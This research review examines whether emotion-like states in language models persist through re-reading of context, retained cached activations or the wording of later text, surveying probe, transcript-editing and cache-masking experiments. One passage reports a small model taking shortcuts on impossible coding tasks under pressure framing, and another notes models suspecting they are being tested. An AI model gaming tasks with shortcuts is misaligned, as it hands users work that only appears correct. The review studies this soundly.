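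We can't separate the three paths using these curves, because the network could attend to the user's message throughout. If an angry user complains about a late parcel, the probe could succeed at the 300th token of the reply because the network still attends to the complaint, because the activations at earlier tokens of the reply retain information about it, or because the reply opened with an apology. Zhang and Zhong explain the decline by what the replies say, so their explanation relies on the wording path. It would be useful to compare the probe with a classifier given only the words of the reply. If its accuracy declined at the same rate, the activations might contain nothing about the user's emotion beyond what those words reveal.

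The probe also identified the user's emotion, which the model might not share. Anger was among the emotions that stayed detectable longest, but in a separate test with no system prompt, a judge model classified only 18% of Qwen's replies to angry messages as angry, and 16% of LLaMA's. The lasting signal may be closer to a representation of the user's anger than to a state like the coding assistant's frustration.

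Reply length may also affect the curves. If some replies ended before the 400th token, the later measurements left out those conversations. Part of the decline, or of the difference between emotions, could then come from differences between the messages that prompt short replies and those that prompt long ones.

The results are compatible with those from Claude. Zhang and Zhong trained their probe to recover the user's emotion from any clue available at each position, whereas the locality findings concern fixed vectors for the emotion relevant to the next words. Claude's other-speaker vectors show that a network can represent a user's emotion during the assistant's turn without expressing that emotion in the reply.

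### Emotion over the course of a story

A study from Goodfire, a company that researches the internal workings of AI models, examined how a model updates its assessment of emotion as a text unfolds. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, gave short generated stories to Llama 3.1 8B, another open-weight model. After each sentence, they asked it to rate how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was, from 0 to 10. They calculated each rating from the probabilities of all 11 possible answers:

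rating = (0 × p₀ + 1 × p₁ + … + 10 × p₁₀) / 10

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the answer i. Dividing by 10 puts the rating between 0 and 1.

In one story, the happiness rating drops when the hero falls into a hole. Sadness rises when he finds frightened creatures trapped further down, and both changes reverse when he rescues them. The researchers then reran the stories without asking about emotion and recorded the activations at the last token of each sentence. A linear probe on these activations predicted the ratings with a typical error of 0.09, or about 0.9 points on the ten-point scale. Goodfire's *Meandering on Manifolds*, a plain-language account of the work, describes the activations as moving along a curved surface of emotions as the story changes.

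So the activations at the end of a sentence hold information about the emotional tone of the story so far, even when nobody has asked for it. This doesn't necessarily mean the information is more persistent than the signals in Claude, because the two studies measured different things. Bigelow and colleagues asked about the story as a whole, so the probe could succeed without tracking any character's emotional state. The network also doesn't seem to track emotion in a special way, because the same method predicted ratings for a set of arbitrary concepts almost as well, with an error of 0.11.

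The entire story also stayed in the context. At each full stop, the network could have attended to all the earlier sentences and assessed the tone afresh, or it could have updated an assessment stored at the previous full stop, which would use the retained-state path. The most recent sentence alone may explain much of the probe's accuracy, since a rescue is good evidence of how the story ends, even without information about the hole.

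The study does support one finding from the work on Claude, that emotion representations are arranged much like human ratings of how pleasant and how intense emotions are. In Llama, the distances between the six emotions correlated with those in the human ratings at 0.93. In Claude, the two main axes of the emotion vectors correlated with the same human dimensions at 0.81 and 0.66. This arrangement therefore appears in models from different developers, but it is unknown whether locality does too. Neither Bigelow and colleagues nor Zhang and Zhong repeated the comparison of "hard" and "good" or the test with references to two people, and no other study of an open-weight model appears to have done so.

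As a simple first test, a researcher could insert the same few neutral sentences into the stories after a frightening passage and after a happy one, then compare the emotion readings at each neutral word. If the readings differed only at the first few words and again when the characters returned, Llama would resemble Claude. If they differed throughout, the researcher would still have to find out whether the difference at each word came from the emotional passage or from the neutral words before it.

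## What can be learned by deleting or rewriting the emotional text?

In all of these probe experiments, the emotional text stayed in the context, so the network could attend to it at any later token. Researchers have also run several versions of a test that removes or rewrites that text, which requires editing the transcript but no access to the activations. The results show which words an emotional tone depends on, but not whether the tone lasts in later activations, because the edit replaces those activations too.

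### Why an edited transcript cannot separate the explanations

Let C be the coding assistant's complaint, and let L be everything after it, up to the point where the assistant starts the email. In the unedited conversation, the model draws the email from

P(email | earlier text, C, L)

If the user deletes the complaint and the software reprocesses the rest, the model draws it from

P(email | earlier text, L)

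The tokens determine every cached state, so these probabilities depend only on the edited text. Reprocessing has also replaced the old cached states of L, which might have held a trace of frustration.

Both explanations predict that the email will be courteous once the complaint is removed. The context-borne explanation predicts this because the assistant has no complaint to re-read, and the activation-borne explanation does because the states that carried the frustration disappeared with the complaint.

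If the email is still curt after the edit, activations left over from the complaint cannot explain it, because the model never processed the complaint in the edited run. The complaint can affect that run only through any remaining words that it led someone to write. Either those words keep the email curt, or the assistant would have written a curt email anyway.

If L stays the same word for word, deleting the complaint measures its direct effect, through re-reading and retained states together. Suppose a judge scores many emails for curtness, and the average is 6 for the unedited conversation, 4 after the deletion and 1 for a similar conversation in which nobody was ever upset. The difference between 6 and 4 reflects the complaint's direct effect, and the difference between 4 and 1 reflects the words of L. This split is approximate, since the paths may reinforce each other. To separate re-reading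 from retained states, a researcher would have to hide the complaint but keep the old cached states of L, which no edit to the transcript can do.

The same reasoning applies to other edits. In every row below, a courteous email fits both explanations.

| Edit | What the assistant has in context | What a curt email could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the complaint | The failed attempts, the later replies and the email request | The failures or the later replies keep it curt, or it is the assistant's usual style |
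| Rewrite the complaint neutrally | "Three attempts have failed" in place of the complaint | The same, or the facts in the rewrite are enough |
| Replace it with a passage of equal length | A paragraph about how test suites work in place of the complaint | The same as for deletion, but with the length held constant |
| Start a new conversation | The email request | The assistant's usual style |
| Continue from a summary | A short account of the session and the email request | The summary's tone or facts keep it curt, or it is the usual style |
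| Add calming text | Everything, plus a reassuring message | The complaint still has an effect, by any path |

### Facts, reasons and length

"I'm frustrated and nothing works" conveys both frustration and the fact that the session has gone badly, which could be a reason to keep the email short. A neutral rewrite removes the emotional wording but keeps that information. If the email becomes courteous after the rewrite, the emotional wording probably mattered, but if it stays curt, the facts may be enough to explain the tone. In the Tylenol messages, changing only the dose was enough to raise Claude's "afraid" reading.

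The distress study of Gemma shows how easily an edit can remove the reason for an emotion instead of the emotion itself. In the eight-turn test, the user rejected Gemma's answers in a neutral tone, with messages such as "No, that's not right." When Soligo and colleagues replaced these rejections with "Continue", "Okay" and "Go on", Gemma's mean frustration score stayed flat at about 1.7 instead of climbing turn by turn, although the puzzles were still impossible. The edit removed hardly any emotional text, but it did remove the user's verdict that the answers were wrong. The researchers conclude that negative feedback drives the distress more than being stuck does. That seems right, but the result provides little evidence about how an emotion persists once it has begun.

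The opposite approach keeps the task fixed and varies the emotional framing. Usman (2026), in *Under Pressure*, gave a very small model, Qwen 3.5 0.8B, four coding tasks with impossible constraints, each followed by a message framed in one of eight ways, including calm, pressure, shame, curiosity and threat. Across 160 conversations, signs of a shortcut were most common under the pressure framing, appearing in 11 of 20 runs. The model was more often openly honest under the calm and curious framings. But a message that applies pressure may also suggest that a quick result matters more than a correct one, so the framings can differ in the reasons they give as well as in their tone. The labels also may not reflect what the network represents. Usman found that messages of approval and urgency, which sound quite different, shifted the activations in almost the same direction (a similarity of 0.957,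 where 1 would mean identical directions).

Deletion also shortens the conversation, which moves the later text closer to the opening instructions and shifts attention from the complaint to the remaining text. Either change could affect the email even if the deleted passage had no emotional content. Replacing the complaint with an unrelated passage of the same length controls for this. Using several such passages would be better, because any single one has its own tone.

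The researcher must also decide where the complaint begins. Soligo and colleagues looked for emotion inside Gemma by converting its middle-layer activations into scores for 1,200 emotion-related tokens. In frustrated conversations, the scores for every emotion except joy were already raised 20 to 40 tokens before the first emotional word. If a researcher deleted the text from that word onward, the earlier tokens would keep the same cached states, because a token's state never depends on later tokens. A frustrated continuation would therefore be unsurprising, and would show that the failed attempts before the complaint were enough to produce the frustration.

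### The assistant's own later replies

Suppose that, between the complaint and the email request, the assistant answered two small questions in a few clipped words each. Deleting only the complaint leaves those answers in place, and they make another clipped answer more likely. A fair test has to neutralise them too, or at least measure their effect.

Soligo and colleagues measured how much Gemma's own earlier replies add to its frustration by keeping the rejections and replacing each of those replies with "[Previous response omitted]". On the impossible puzzles, the mean frustration score still rose, but only from 1.7 to 3.4, and about 14% of replies scored 5 or higher by the fifth turn. The researchers compare this with about 80% in unedited conversations. They do not say which turn the 80% comes from, but it may be the eighth, because it is close to their other results for that turn. In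 an earlier version of the experiment, which used a different judge and included some solvable puzzles, 34% of Gemma's replies scored 5 or higher by the fifth turn of an unedited conversation. So the model's own replies do seem to amplify its frustration, but the effect may be much smaller than the difference between 14% and 80%.

It is also unclear what in those replies caused the frustration, because they contained both emotional language and a record of failed arithmetic, and the placeholder removed both. In a shorter account of the work, Soligo and colleagues suggest that early, less emotional replies prime the model for increasingly emotional ones. If so, the wording path would operate at every turn. To test this, a researcher could rewrite each reply in neutral language and leave the arithmetic unchanged. If the frustration then stayed low, the emotional wording would be the likely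 cause, but if it climbed as before, the failures would be enough to produce it.

The frustration in the model's replies still rose to 3.4 when it had only the puzzle, some neutrally worded rejections and a row of placeholders. It must have produced that frustration from an unemotional record of failure. The coding assistant could do the same after the user deletes its complaint, so a curt email wouldn't have to be left over from the earlier frustration.

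A researcher can also do the reverse and give emotional text to a model that did not write it. Soligo and colleagues tried this with a calmer version of Gemma, which they had trained to prefer the calm reply in 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies to number puzzles. The training reduced the share of its replies that scored 5 or higher in the main tests from 35% to 0.3%. They then took some of the original model's most distressed replies, with scores of at least 7, cut the last 200 tokens, had Claude paraphrase the rest, and let the calmer model continue. 38% of the continuations scored 5 or higher.

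The calmer model received only text from the other model, and Claude had reworded it. Emotional text is therefore enough to bring on frustrated writing, without any activations from the run in which the frustration arose. This fits well with the explanation that the context carries the emotional state, but it doesn't rule out the explanation that activations do. The calmer model computed its own cached states as it processed the text, and its continuation may have relied on the states of later tokens as much as on those of the emotional words.

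In the same study, the researchers took ten of Gemma's replies to number puzzles that had scored at least 5 for frustration, kept only a paraphrase of the first 20 tokens of each, and had the model continue from there 50 times. Only 6% of the continuations scored at least 5. This drop may not be due to deleting the emotional text, because the researchers had chosen the replies for their frustration, and a fresh reply to the same conversation would usually be calmer. The selection doesn't undermine the study's own comparison, which was between different models continuing from the same starting points. A deletion test would need many fresh replies to the unedited conversation as its baseline.

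An editor may be unable to change some of a model's own words, such as hidden reasoning that stays in the context. Soligo and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning in the models they tested, but they note that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 may still have used hidden reasoning.

### New conversations and summaries

A new conversation should restore the assistant's usual tone under either explanation, so it is most useful as a baseline. We need that baseline to tell whether the first email was unusually curt.

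The user could instead paste the whole old conversation into the new one. Soligo and colleagues did something similar when they put the full history into a single user message, with Gemma's earlier answers quoted after "Previously you responded". By the eighth turn, the mean frustration score was 5.7 and 77% of replies scored 5 or higher, about the same as in ordinary conversations.

When the failed attempts are pasted into a user's message, the network computes different cached states for them than it would in an ordinary chat. The frustration was just as strong, so it evidently doesn't depend on the exact states that arise when the model writes the replies as its own turns. But the model could rebuild an equivalent set of states from the pasted history, including any trace of early frustration in later tokens. The experiment shows that the content of the transcript is enough to produce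 the frustration, but it doesn't show how the model uses that content.

Continuing from a summary falls between these two tests. Some assistants do this automatically when a conversation gets too long. The model might condense the coding session to "The assistant tried three times to fix the program. The tests still fail. The user now wants an email about a meeting." The software then discards the original text and its cached states. The model could see the complaint when it wrote the summary, so the complaint's tone may have influenced the wording. The complaint can now affect the email only through that wording.

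If the email is still curt, we should look for the reason in the summary, perhaps in a word such as "struggled" or in the report of three failures. If it is courteous, the model may have left the frustration out of the summary. Xu, Zhu and colleagues give some reason to expect this in *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models*. They had Gemma, two versions of Llama, and Claude continue or answer social media posts about climate change. The models stayed on topic but consistently weakened the negative emotions, often turning them neutral or positive. Summarizing is a different task, but a model that softens other people's anger may well soften its own. Models asked to rewrite a complaint "with the same emotion" may also soften it.

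A researcher could separate the effect of tone from that of facts by running the coding session twice with identical failures, once with the complaint and once without. The model would summarise each session, then write an email from each summary. If the emails differed, the difference would have to come from the wording of the summaries. A person could then write a third summary containing only the facts that both sessions share. If the email written from that summary is courteous, the failures alone did not cause the curtness.

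### Edits that the model may notice

Editing a conversation can leave visible signs. If the user deletes the assistant's apology but keeps their own reply, "No need to apologise", the reply no longer makes sense. A calm paragraph may differ in style from the agitated ones on either side, and a placeholder such as "[Previous response omitted]" makes the edit obvious. If the assistant notices any of these signs, it may become guarded and formal, which a judge could mistake for calm or curtness.

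Models comment on conversations that seem artificial, even when nobody has edited them. When Soligo and colleagues had models' answers repeatedly rejected, one reply from Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility that "you're testing whether I'll eventually fabricate an answer". Grok 4.1 suspected a "classic jailbreak tactic", an attempt to trick it into breaking its rules. Both were reacting to the user's persistence. An altered turn might give a model another clue that the conversation is artificial, and a model that noticed it might not mention it.

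The best protection against differences introduced by editing is to have the same writer produce both an emotional and a neutral rewrite of the original complaint, with the same facts and length. Any awkwardness is then likely to be similar in both, which it might not be if the neutral rewrite were compared with the original. Soligo and colleagues used part of this method when they had Claude paraphrase all the truncated replies, so that models from other families would not have to continue text in Gemma's style. It also helps to ask separate copies of the model whether each conversation seems to have been altered. If they flag the neutral version more often than the emotional one, the comparison is unreliable.

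### Adding calming text

Users often try to reassure the assistant without editing the transcript, by saying something like "No problem, those tests were hard. Let's do something easier." This is the weakest of the six tests because it leaves the complaint and all the old cached states in place. A courteous email would show that new text can outweigh old text or change how the model interprets it. A curt one would show that the complaint still has an effect, but that effect could come through any of the three paths.

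The best-known example of this test used GPT-4, which is now several generations old. In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (2025), Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues gave the model a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure how anxious a person feels at that moment. Its 20 items include "I am tense", and total scores run from 20 to 80. The researchers use "anxiety" only as a metaphor for the model's answers. With no other text in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 30.8, which would count as little or no anxiety in a person. It averaged 67.8 after a first-person account of a traumatic experience, about 300 words long, and 44.4 when a relaxation exercise of similar length followed the account.

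The exercise thus removed about 63% of the increase, and the score stayed well above the baseline. The researchers presented each of the 20 items in a separate call to GPT-4, with the traumatic account and the exercise placed before the item each time. GPT-4 therefore processed the account again before every answer, so the effect had no chance to wear off as anxiety might in a person. The size of the remaining effect depended on both texts. After an account of military combat, the average across the exercises was still 61.6, while an exercise that ChatGPT had written for chatbots brought the average across the accounts down to 35.6.

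The study also contains a deletion test, although Ben-Zion and colleagues don't describe it as one. Deleting the account from one of the prompts leaves the baseline prompt, which has a score of 30.8. The score is guaranteed to return to baseline because the model is answering the same prompt as before. It would do so even if GPT-4's later activations had retained anxiety whenever the account was present.

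The researchers' controls support the claim that the emotional content mattered. They replaced the traumatic account with a text of the same length about legislatures with two chambers, and the relaxation exercise with part of a vacuum cleaner manual. The text about legislatures raised the score less than any of the traumatic accounts did, and the manual lowered it less than any of the exercises did, so length alone doesn't explain the changes.

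Reassurance had a similar partial effect on Gemma. Soligo and colleagues added a message to the start of the conversation describing the model as naturally calm, and ended each rejection with encouragement. In three-turn conversations, the mean frustration score fell from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of replies still scored 5 or higher. Because the reassurance was there from the first turn, it may have prevented frustration more than relieved it. It also changed what a failed attempt meant, because one of the added lines told Gemma that finding a solution and proving the puzzle impossible would both be "wins".

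*The Spite Doesn't Vanish*, an unreviewed preprint, draws a much stronger conclusion from a test of this type. It reports that language models have "emotional inertia", meaning that when told to calm down, they write that they are calm while their activations stay far from the baseline. The preprint covers models of four designs, including one with 1.1 billion parameters and one that had not been trained on human feedback. It gives "inertia ratios" of 0.77 to 1.12, which appear to be the distance from baseline after the command divided by the distance during the emotion. If so, 0.77 means that about a quarter of the shift has gone, and 1.12 means that it has grown by 12%.

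Even if these measurements are right, they don't show that the activations carried the emotion. The preprint's summary describes a command to calm down but mentions no run in which the emotional turns were removed. If those turns stayed in the context, as they do in an ordinary conversation, the network could attend to them at every token after the command. We would then expect the activations to stay far from the baseline even if the text carried the emotion. A ratio near 1 may mean only that most of the relevant text was still there.

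Activations can also move away from the baseline for reasons other than emotion. Any difference in the earlier text almost surely changes them, and "calm down" adds text that implies somebody is upset. The preprint reports that while models were writing phrases such as "I'm approaching this calmly", their activations were 1.2 to 1.5 times as far from the baseline as during the emotion itself, which it calls "output masking". But those activations may represent the instruction, the effort to comply or the denial of an emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues found separate vectors for such denial in Claude. The ratios of 1.2 to 1.5 are also above the range of 0.77 to 1.12 given for all the emotions tested, so the two sets of figures presumably come from different measures.

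Two further runs would help test the claim. In one, the researchers would give an equally long but unemotional command, such as an instruction to answer in complete sentences, to see how far any new instruction moves the activations. In the other, they would delete the emotional turns, keep the command and the model's reply to it, and process the conversation again. If the activations were still as far from the baseline, the command and reply would be enough to explain the distance, and there would be no inertia to explain. If the activations moved back towards the baseline, the emotional turns would have mattered, but the researchers still wouldn't know whether the model had been re-reading those turns or using information stored at later tokens.

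## What remains when earlier text is hidden but later cached states are kept?

To distinguish re-reading from retained states, researchers would have to hide the complaint's cached states and keep the later ones, instead of editing the transcript. Engineers already hide text from language models this way, usually to save memory or to correct outdated information without reprocessing a long text. Their experiments show that later cached states can carry information from the hidden text and that the model can use it. But these experiments tested facts, secret codes, decisions under a rule and mathematical reasoning, not emotion. The results would extend to the coding assistant only if the network stored the frustration at later, neutral tokens and the stored frustration affected the tone of the email.

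### Masking, rebuilding, compaction and rolling caches

An attention weight is proportional to the exponential of the match score between query and key. Masking sets the source passage's scores to minus infinity, so its weights become 0 and all the attention goes to other tokens. Zhou and colleagues keep the mask in place from the start of the question to the end of the answer. The mask doesn't change the cache, which still contains the states of the later text that the model computed while the source passage was visible. Masking therefore stops the model from re-reading the passage, but the passage can still affect the answer through those retained states and through the wording of the later text.

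Rebuilding keeps the source passage masked and also recomputes the cached states of all the text after it, leaving that text's words and positions unchanged. The source passage can then affect the model's answer only through the wording of the later text. If the model answers differently with the mask alone than it does after rebuilding, the old cached states must account for the difference.

Compaction tests whether position matters. Many current models encode a token's position by rotating its query and key vectors by an angle that depends on that position. Compaction removes the source passage's rows from the cache and rotates the later keys to close the gap in positions, without recomputing their content. Deletion with recomputation changes both positions and content, so comparing it with compaction and rebuilding shows which change affects the answers.

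A rolling cache hides text gradually. It holds the keys and values for a fixed number of tokens, such as 512. The network processes each new token using everything in the cache, adds that token's keys and values, and discards the oldest ones without recomputing the rest. Tokens that follow the complaint therefore keep the states computed while it was still in the cache, and those states can carry information about it to tokens that arrive after it is gone.

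| Operation | States of the complaint | States of the later text | Paths left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | In the cache, but blocked | Unchanged | Retained-state and wording |
| Compaction | Removed | Moved, with the same content | Retained-state and wording |
| Rolling cache | Removed when they become the oldest | Unchanged | Retained-state and wording |
| Rebuilding | In the cache, but blocked | Recomputed at the same positions | Wording |
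| Deletion with recomputation | Removed | Recomputed at new positions | Wording |

### A decision that outlasts its source

Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, changed the earlier text instead of hiding it. Prefill is the pass in which the network processes a prompt before it writes anything. One prompt, for a customer-support assistant, describes an account as belonging to a verified administrator. Under one rule, the assistant must carry out requests from such accounts but refer any request from a suspended user to another team. The prompt then lists thirty neutral rules, some tools and a customer's refund request. Changing the account's role to "suspended_user" changes the correct next step.

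Li compared four caches at the point of decision. One came from the old prompt and one from a fresh run with the new role. In another, Li replaced only the keys and values of the role itself, which takes up two of about 958 tokens. In the last, Li also recomputed everything after the role. The score for an edited cache is the share of the change in the decision that it reproduces:

recovery = (edited − old) / (fresh − old)

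A recovery of 0 means the model decides as if the role had never changed, and 1 means it decides as if the new role had been there from the start. Replacing only the role's own states gave a recovery of −0.028 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.005 in Gemma-2-9B, so the models followed the old role even though they could attend to the new one. Recomputing the later states as well gave 1.0. Li concludes that the network works out the decision while it processes the prompt and stores it at later tokens. In the prompt that Li examined position by position, the most influential later tokens were the punctuation at the end of the rule and some words of the final instruction.

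Those later tokens might hold only a copy of the old role. To check, Li kept the role the same and changed which role the rule restricted, which reversed the correct decision. Li then moved the states of all the text after the changed word from one run into the other. This transferred the decision almost exactly, with a recovery of 0.998 to 1.009 in three models, whereas moving only the changed word's states had almost no effect. A copied role can't explain this, because both runs had the same role.

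A copy of the rule's changed word could still explain the result if the model compared that word with the role only at the end. Li's timing measurements make this less likely. The decision could be read from later tokens about a third of the way through the network's layers, but the answer at the token where the model makes its choice was settled only about three quarters of the way through.

Li also took later cached states from a run that reached the opposite decision and put them into a cache whose text called for a different one. The model's decision matched the planted states rather than the readable text almost every time, and planting the states of a handful of tokens was enough. In the main three models, moving the states at the eight most influential later positions reproduced 0.74 to 0.79 of the decision, compared with at most 0.035 for eight random positions. The contrast was weaker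 in a further test on other models, with 0.95 for the influential positions and 0.48 for random ones, so the stored decision isn't always concentrated in so few positions.

Inserted cached states can therefore override the text, as can the recurrent states that Zeng and colleagues copied between runs. The experiment with replaced roles is more natural in one respect, because the network itself computed the old conclusion from the old text.

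New text could override the stored decision too. When Li added a line at the end saying that the role had changed, the model almost always chose correctly. A more forceful line, telling it to disregard its earlier conclusion and re-evaluate, worked less well, with a probability of 0.81 for the right action. When Qwen3-8B reasoned in writing before deciding, replacing only the role's own states fully restored the right decision, but without reasoning the same edit had no effect. In one recorded case, the model wrote 926 tokens of reasoning with the edited cache, compared with 249 in a fresh run. It apparently returned to the role and worked out the decision again. A coding assistant that reasons before it writes the email could likewise return to the transcript instead of relying on the later states.

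### How much still depends on the source

Li claims that the field's own states drive less than 1% of the decision, but some of Li's results are higher. Replacing only those states gave a recovery of 0.137 in Mistral-7B, and 0.55 in Llama-3.1-70B when the field was part of a block of user memory that Li had processed separately and inserted into the cache. The claim also applies only when the model answers without written reasoning.

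In an independent check, Zhou and colleagues gave three models 600 short histories in which some facts changed. In one example, Mike Mignola created the character Abe Sapien and works for Dark Horse Comics, while Andrew Stanton works for Pixar. An update then makes Stanton the creator. When asked who employs the character's creator, a model should now answer Pixar for the present and Dark Horse Comics for the earlier records. The researchers hid the outdated records and asked both kinds of question. The table shows the share of questions about the earlier records that each model answered correctly.

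| Model | Full access | Masked | Compacted | Rebuilt | Deleted and recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 97% | 82.3% | 82.2% | 44.8% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 88.2% | 74% | 74% | 32.7% | 33.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85.8% | 80.2% | 81.3% | 60.3% | 60% |

With the old record masked, Qwen3-32B still answered most historical questions. Its accuracy fell by another 37.5 points when the researchers rebuilt the later states, although the visible words and their positions were the same. Compaction made almost no difference. The original cached states of the later text must therefore have held usable information about the hidden record.

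But Qwen3-32B lost 14.7 points from masking alone, which is hard to reconcile with a contribution of less than 1% from the source. The loss may understate how much the model normally relies on re-reading, since the later states can partly make up for a missing source. Li's prompts gave the rule and the customer's request before the text leading up to the decision, so the network could compute the answer while processing that text. Zhou and colleagues asked their question after the history, so the network had to process the history without any information about which of many possible answers it would need.

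The two measures also differ because Li tested a new role that conflicted with an old conclusion, and a source that is overridden in a conflict may still matter when nothing contradicts it. So the 1% figure is plausible for decisions that the network can make early, but not as a general estimate. The email falls somewhere between the two cases, since the complaint comes before the network has any email to plan, but the user's request specifies the task before the assistant starts writing.

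The old states held only part of what the models needed. In 520 of the 600 cases, the answer to the historical question was still in the visible text, and those cases accounted for nearly all the net loss from deletion with recomputation. In the comic-book example, "Dark Horse Comics" remained visible, so the later states had to supply only the link to the character's former creator. On questions a model got wrong without any history, masking still did better than recomputation, which suggests that the models weren't just using knowledge from training.

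The same cached states also lowered accuracy on questions about the present. Rebuilding them raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on these questions from 84.2% to 95.7%, apparently because information from the hidden records had been biasing some answers towards the outdated fact. This is closer to the email example than successful recall is, because the lingering information made the model worse at its current task.

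On other tasks, the later states may preserve little of the hidden text. Zhou and colleagues had models answer questions about successive versions of Wikipedia articles, mostly about earlier versions or changes between them. Qwen3.8-27B gave complete answers to 68.3% of the questions with full access, but to only 14.1% when the researchers masked all but the final version. When they instead deleted the earlier versions and recomputed the states of the remaining text, the figure was 21.3%, so keeping the old states brought no overall benefit. Masking also disrupted the model's writing, raising the share of answers that reached the length limit from 11.8% to 40.7%. If a masked model wrote a strange email, we would have to consider whether the mask had disrupted its writing in general before attributing the change to emotion.

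### The same words after a different hidden source

Comparing masking with rebuilding shows that the old states matter, but it requires a second pass over the later text. In *Compute Globally, Materialize Locally*, Cai and Cai (2026) used pairs of histories that differ only in an early sentence, which is later hidden. That sentence sets register S to online in one history and offline in the other, and both histories later include "M mirrors S". Cai and Cai removed the cached states of the early sentence, kept those of the later one, and asked the model whether M was online.

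The visible words and their positions were identical in both histories, so neither the visible wording nor a general preference for "online" could explain a difference between the answers. Among pairs whose answers differed, Qwen3-8B's matched the hidden sentences in 99 and contradicted them in none. The counts were 90 to 1 for Ministral-3-8B and 80 to 0 for Gemma-4-12B. In a repeat with 256 pairs, Qwen3-8B's answers depended on the hidden sentence in 131; they matched it in 130 pairs and contradicted it in none. This is the clearest evidence that the retained-state path can change what a model writes. However, these counts exclude pairs in which the hidden sentence had no such effect, which made up almost half of the repeat.

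Whether the model could use the stored information depended on small differences in the wording of the visible sentence. Cai and Cai tried 16 ways of saying that one item takes its state from another. With the full text available, the models averaged 98% accuracy across these wordings. With the source removed, Qwen3-8B was right 94% of the time when the sentence said that an alert flag "was made consistent with" a check result. When the sentence said that the flag "was written from" the result, accuracy was 52%, close to the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

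The information was present in both cases. The researchers tested this with two sources that had opposite states and a later sentence that named one of them at random. A probe at that sentence could succeed only if the network had already computed the named source's state, and the probe succeeded 99% to 100% of the time for every wording. Cached states can therefore hold information that a probe reads easily even when the model answers no better than chance.

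Recovery also depended on how much information was hidden. Qwen3-8B recovered a hidden state with two possible values in 93.4% of cases, but only 22.3% with four values and 15.6% with eight, both close to guessing. It never recovered a three-digit number in 192 attempts. Probes could still identify the four-way and eight-way values almost perfectly, so the information was present but the model mostly could not use it.

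Adding a sentence that asked Qwen3-8B to determine the verdict and record it, without naming the verdict, also raised the rate at which its answers followed the hidden source from 6% to 51%. Cai and Cai found no such effect in ordinary dialogue. They took later remarks from long conversations and hid every turn that gave the answer to a question. Keeping the remarks' original cached states was no better than processing the same remarks afresh (a difference of −0.017 across 1,269 cases). They could have missed a very small effect, since even a remark designed to carry the answer had an effect of only about 0.018 in a separate check. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every neutral turn stores information from earlier turns.

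Cai and Cai also show why researchers need to control the text left in the context so tightly. They examined 247 runs in which a model used tools to research a question, and removed the tool output where the answer first appeared. The model still favoured the right answer in 242 runs, but in 232 the answer remained as text elsewhere. A researcher who didn't check the remaining text could easily have attributed the model's preference to the cached states.

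### Summaries that hold more than their words

In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to divide their reasoning into blocks and write a short summary after each one. The software then removes the block from the cache but keeps the summary's states, which the model computed while it could still attend to the block. To test whether those states contain more information than the summary's words, the researchers sometimes discarded them and reprocessed the summary without the block.

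A version of Qwen3-8B solved 66.1% of the 30 problems in AIME24, a mathematics competition, with the original summary states and 50.8% with the recomputed ones. The higher figure comes from 64 attempts at each problem and the lower one from 8, but a 15-point gap would be large for chance variation between attempts alone.

Part of the gap may come from training. The model was trained only with summary states computed while the block was visible, so the recomputed states were unfamiliar as well as less informative. The score also covers the whole solution, and once the states differed, the model could write different reasoning and summaries, which would add to the initial effect. The experiment shows that recomputing the states harms the reasoning, but not that missing information accounts for the whole 15-point loss.

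In a second experiment, the researchers inserted a random five-digit passcode into one block of reasoning. The summary of that block didn't mention the passcode, but a probe on the summary's cached states identified 60% to 70% of the digits. A probe on the next summary identified 26.7% of them in the 8-billion-parameter model and 23.0% in a 32-billion-parameter one, where guessing would give 10%. The model could not attend to the block while computing that second summary, so the digits must have reached it through the cached states of the first summary. A probe on a summary written before the passcode scored exactly at chance.

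Information can therefore pass from one stretch of later text to the next, with some loss each time. The researchers could detect it up to seven steps away in a much smaller model that they trained on artificial data. But the passcode was irrelevant to the mathematics, and detecting it with a probe doesn't show that it affected the solution.

### How far information can travel

With a rolling cache, there is a limit to how far back this kind of relay can reach. *Thinking Outside the Box* derives it from the number of layers L and the number of positions W that a token can attend to, including its own. Before the first attention layer, a token's vector depends only on the token itself, so its reach into the past is R₀ = 0. At each layer, the token can take in information from a vector W − 1 positions back, and that vector may already contain information from earlier tokens. Each layer therefore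 extends the reach by W − 1:

Rₗ₊₁ = Rₗ + (W − 1)

R_L = L(W − 1)

A network with 32 layers and a window of 512 positions can reach back 32 × 511 = 16,352 tokens. If the complaint were further back than that, it could affect the next word of the email only through the words written since. Within that distance, influence is possible, but useful information may not survive.

The paper measures what does survive by giving five models a text that began with a secret code, continued with filler and ended with a request for the code. The rolling cache held 512 positions. The models chose among four possible codes, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. In a second version, a longer phrase introduced the code. In a third, the text began with a statement that the code would follow a particular marker, and the marker and code appeared later.

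| Model | Code just out of reach | Code 8 tokens further back, longer introduction | Code well out of reach, marker at least 512 tokens after the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 32% | Near 25% | Near 25% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 47% | Near 25% | Near 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 56% | Near 25% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 89% | 39.9% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 100% | 96% | 62.9% |

The high scores in the first results column are weaker evidence than they seem, because the code was removed from the cache just before the model processed the last token of the question. The model could still attend to the code while processing every earlier token of the question, so it may have copied the code into those tokens' cached states, where it had to last for only one step.

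The marker experiment is a better test. The code was 32 to 256 tokens beyond the final window and had left the cache before the short question began, so any information about it had to be in the filler's cached states, which were computed before the question appeared. When the marker followed the instruction by less than a full window, Muse Glimmer, an open model from Meta, averaged 95.4% and Mistral 54.2%. When the gap was at least 512 tokens, they averaged 62.9% and 39.9%. When the models processed only the last 512 tokens afresh, they scored near 25%, so the visible words did not reveal the code.

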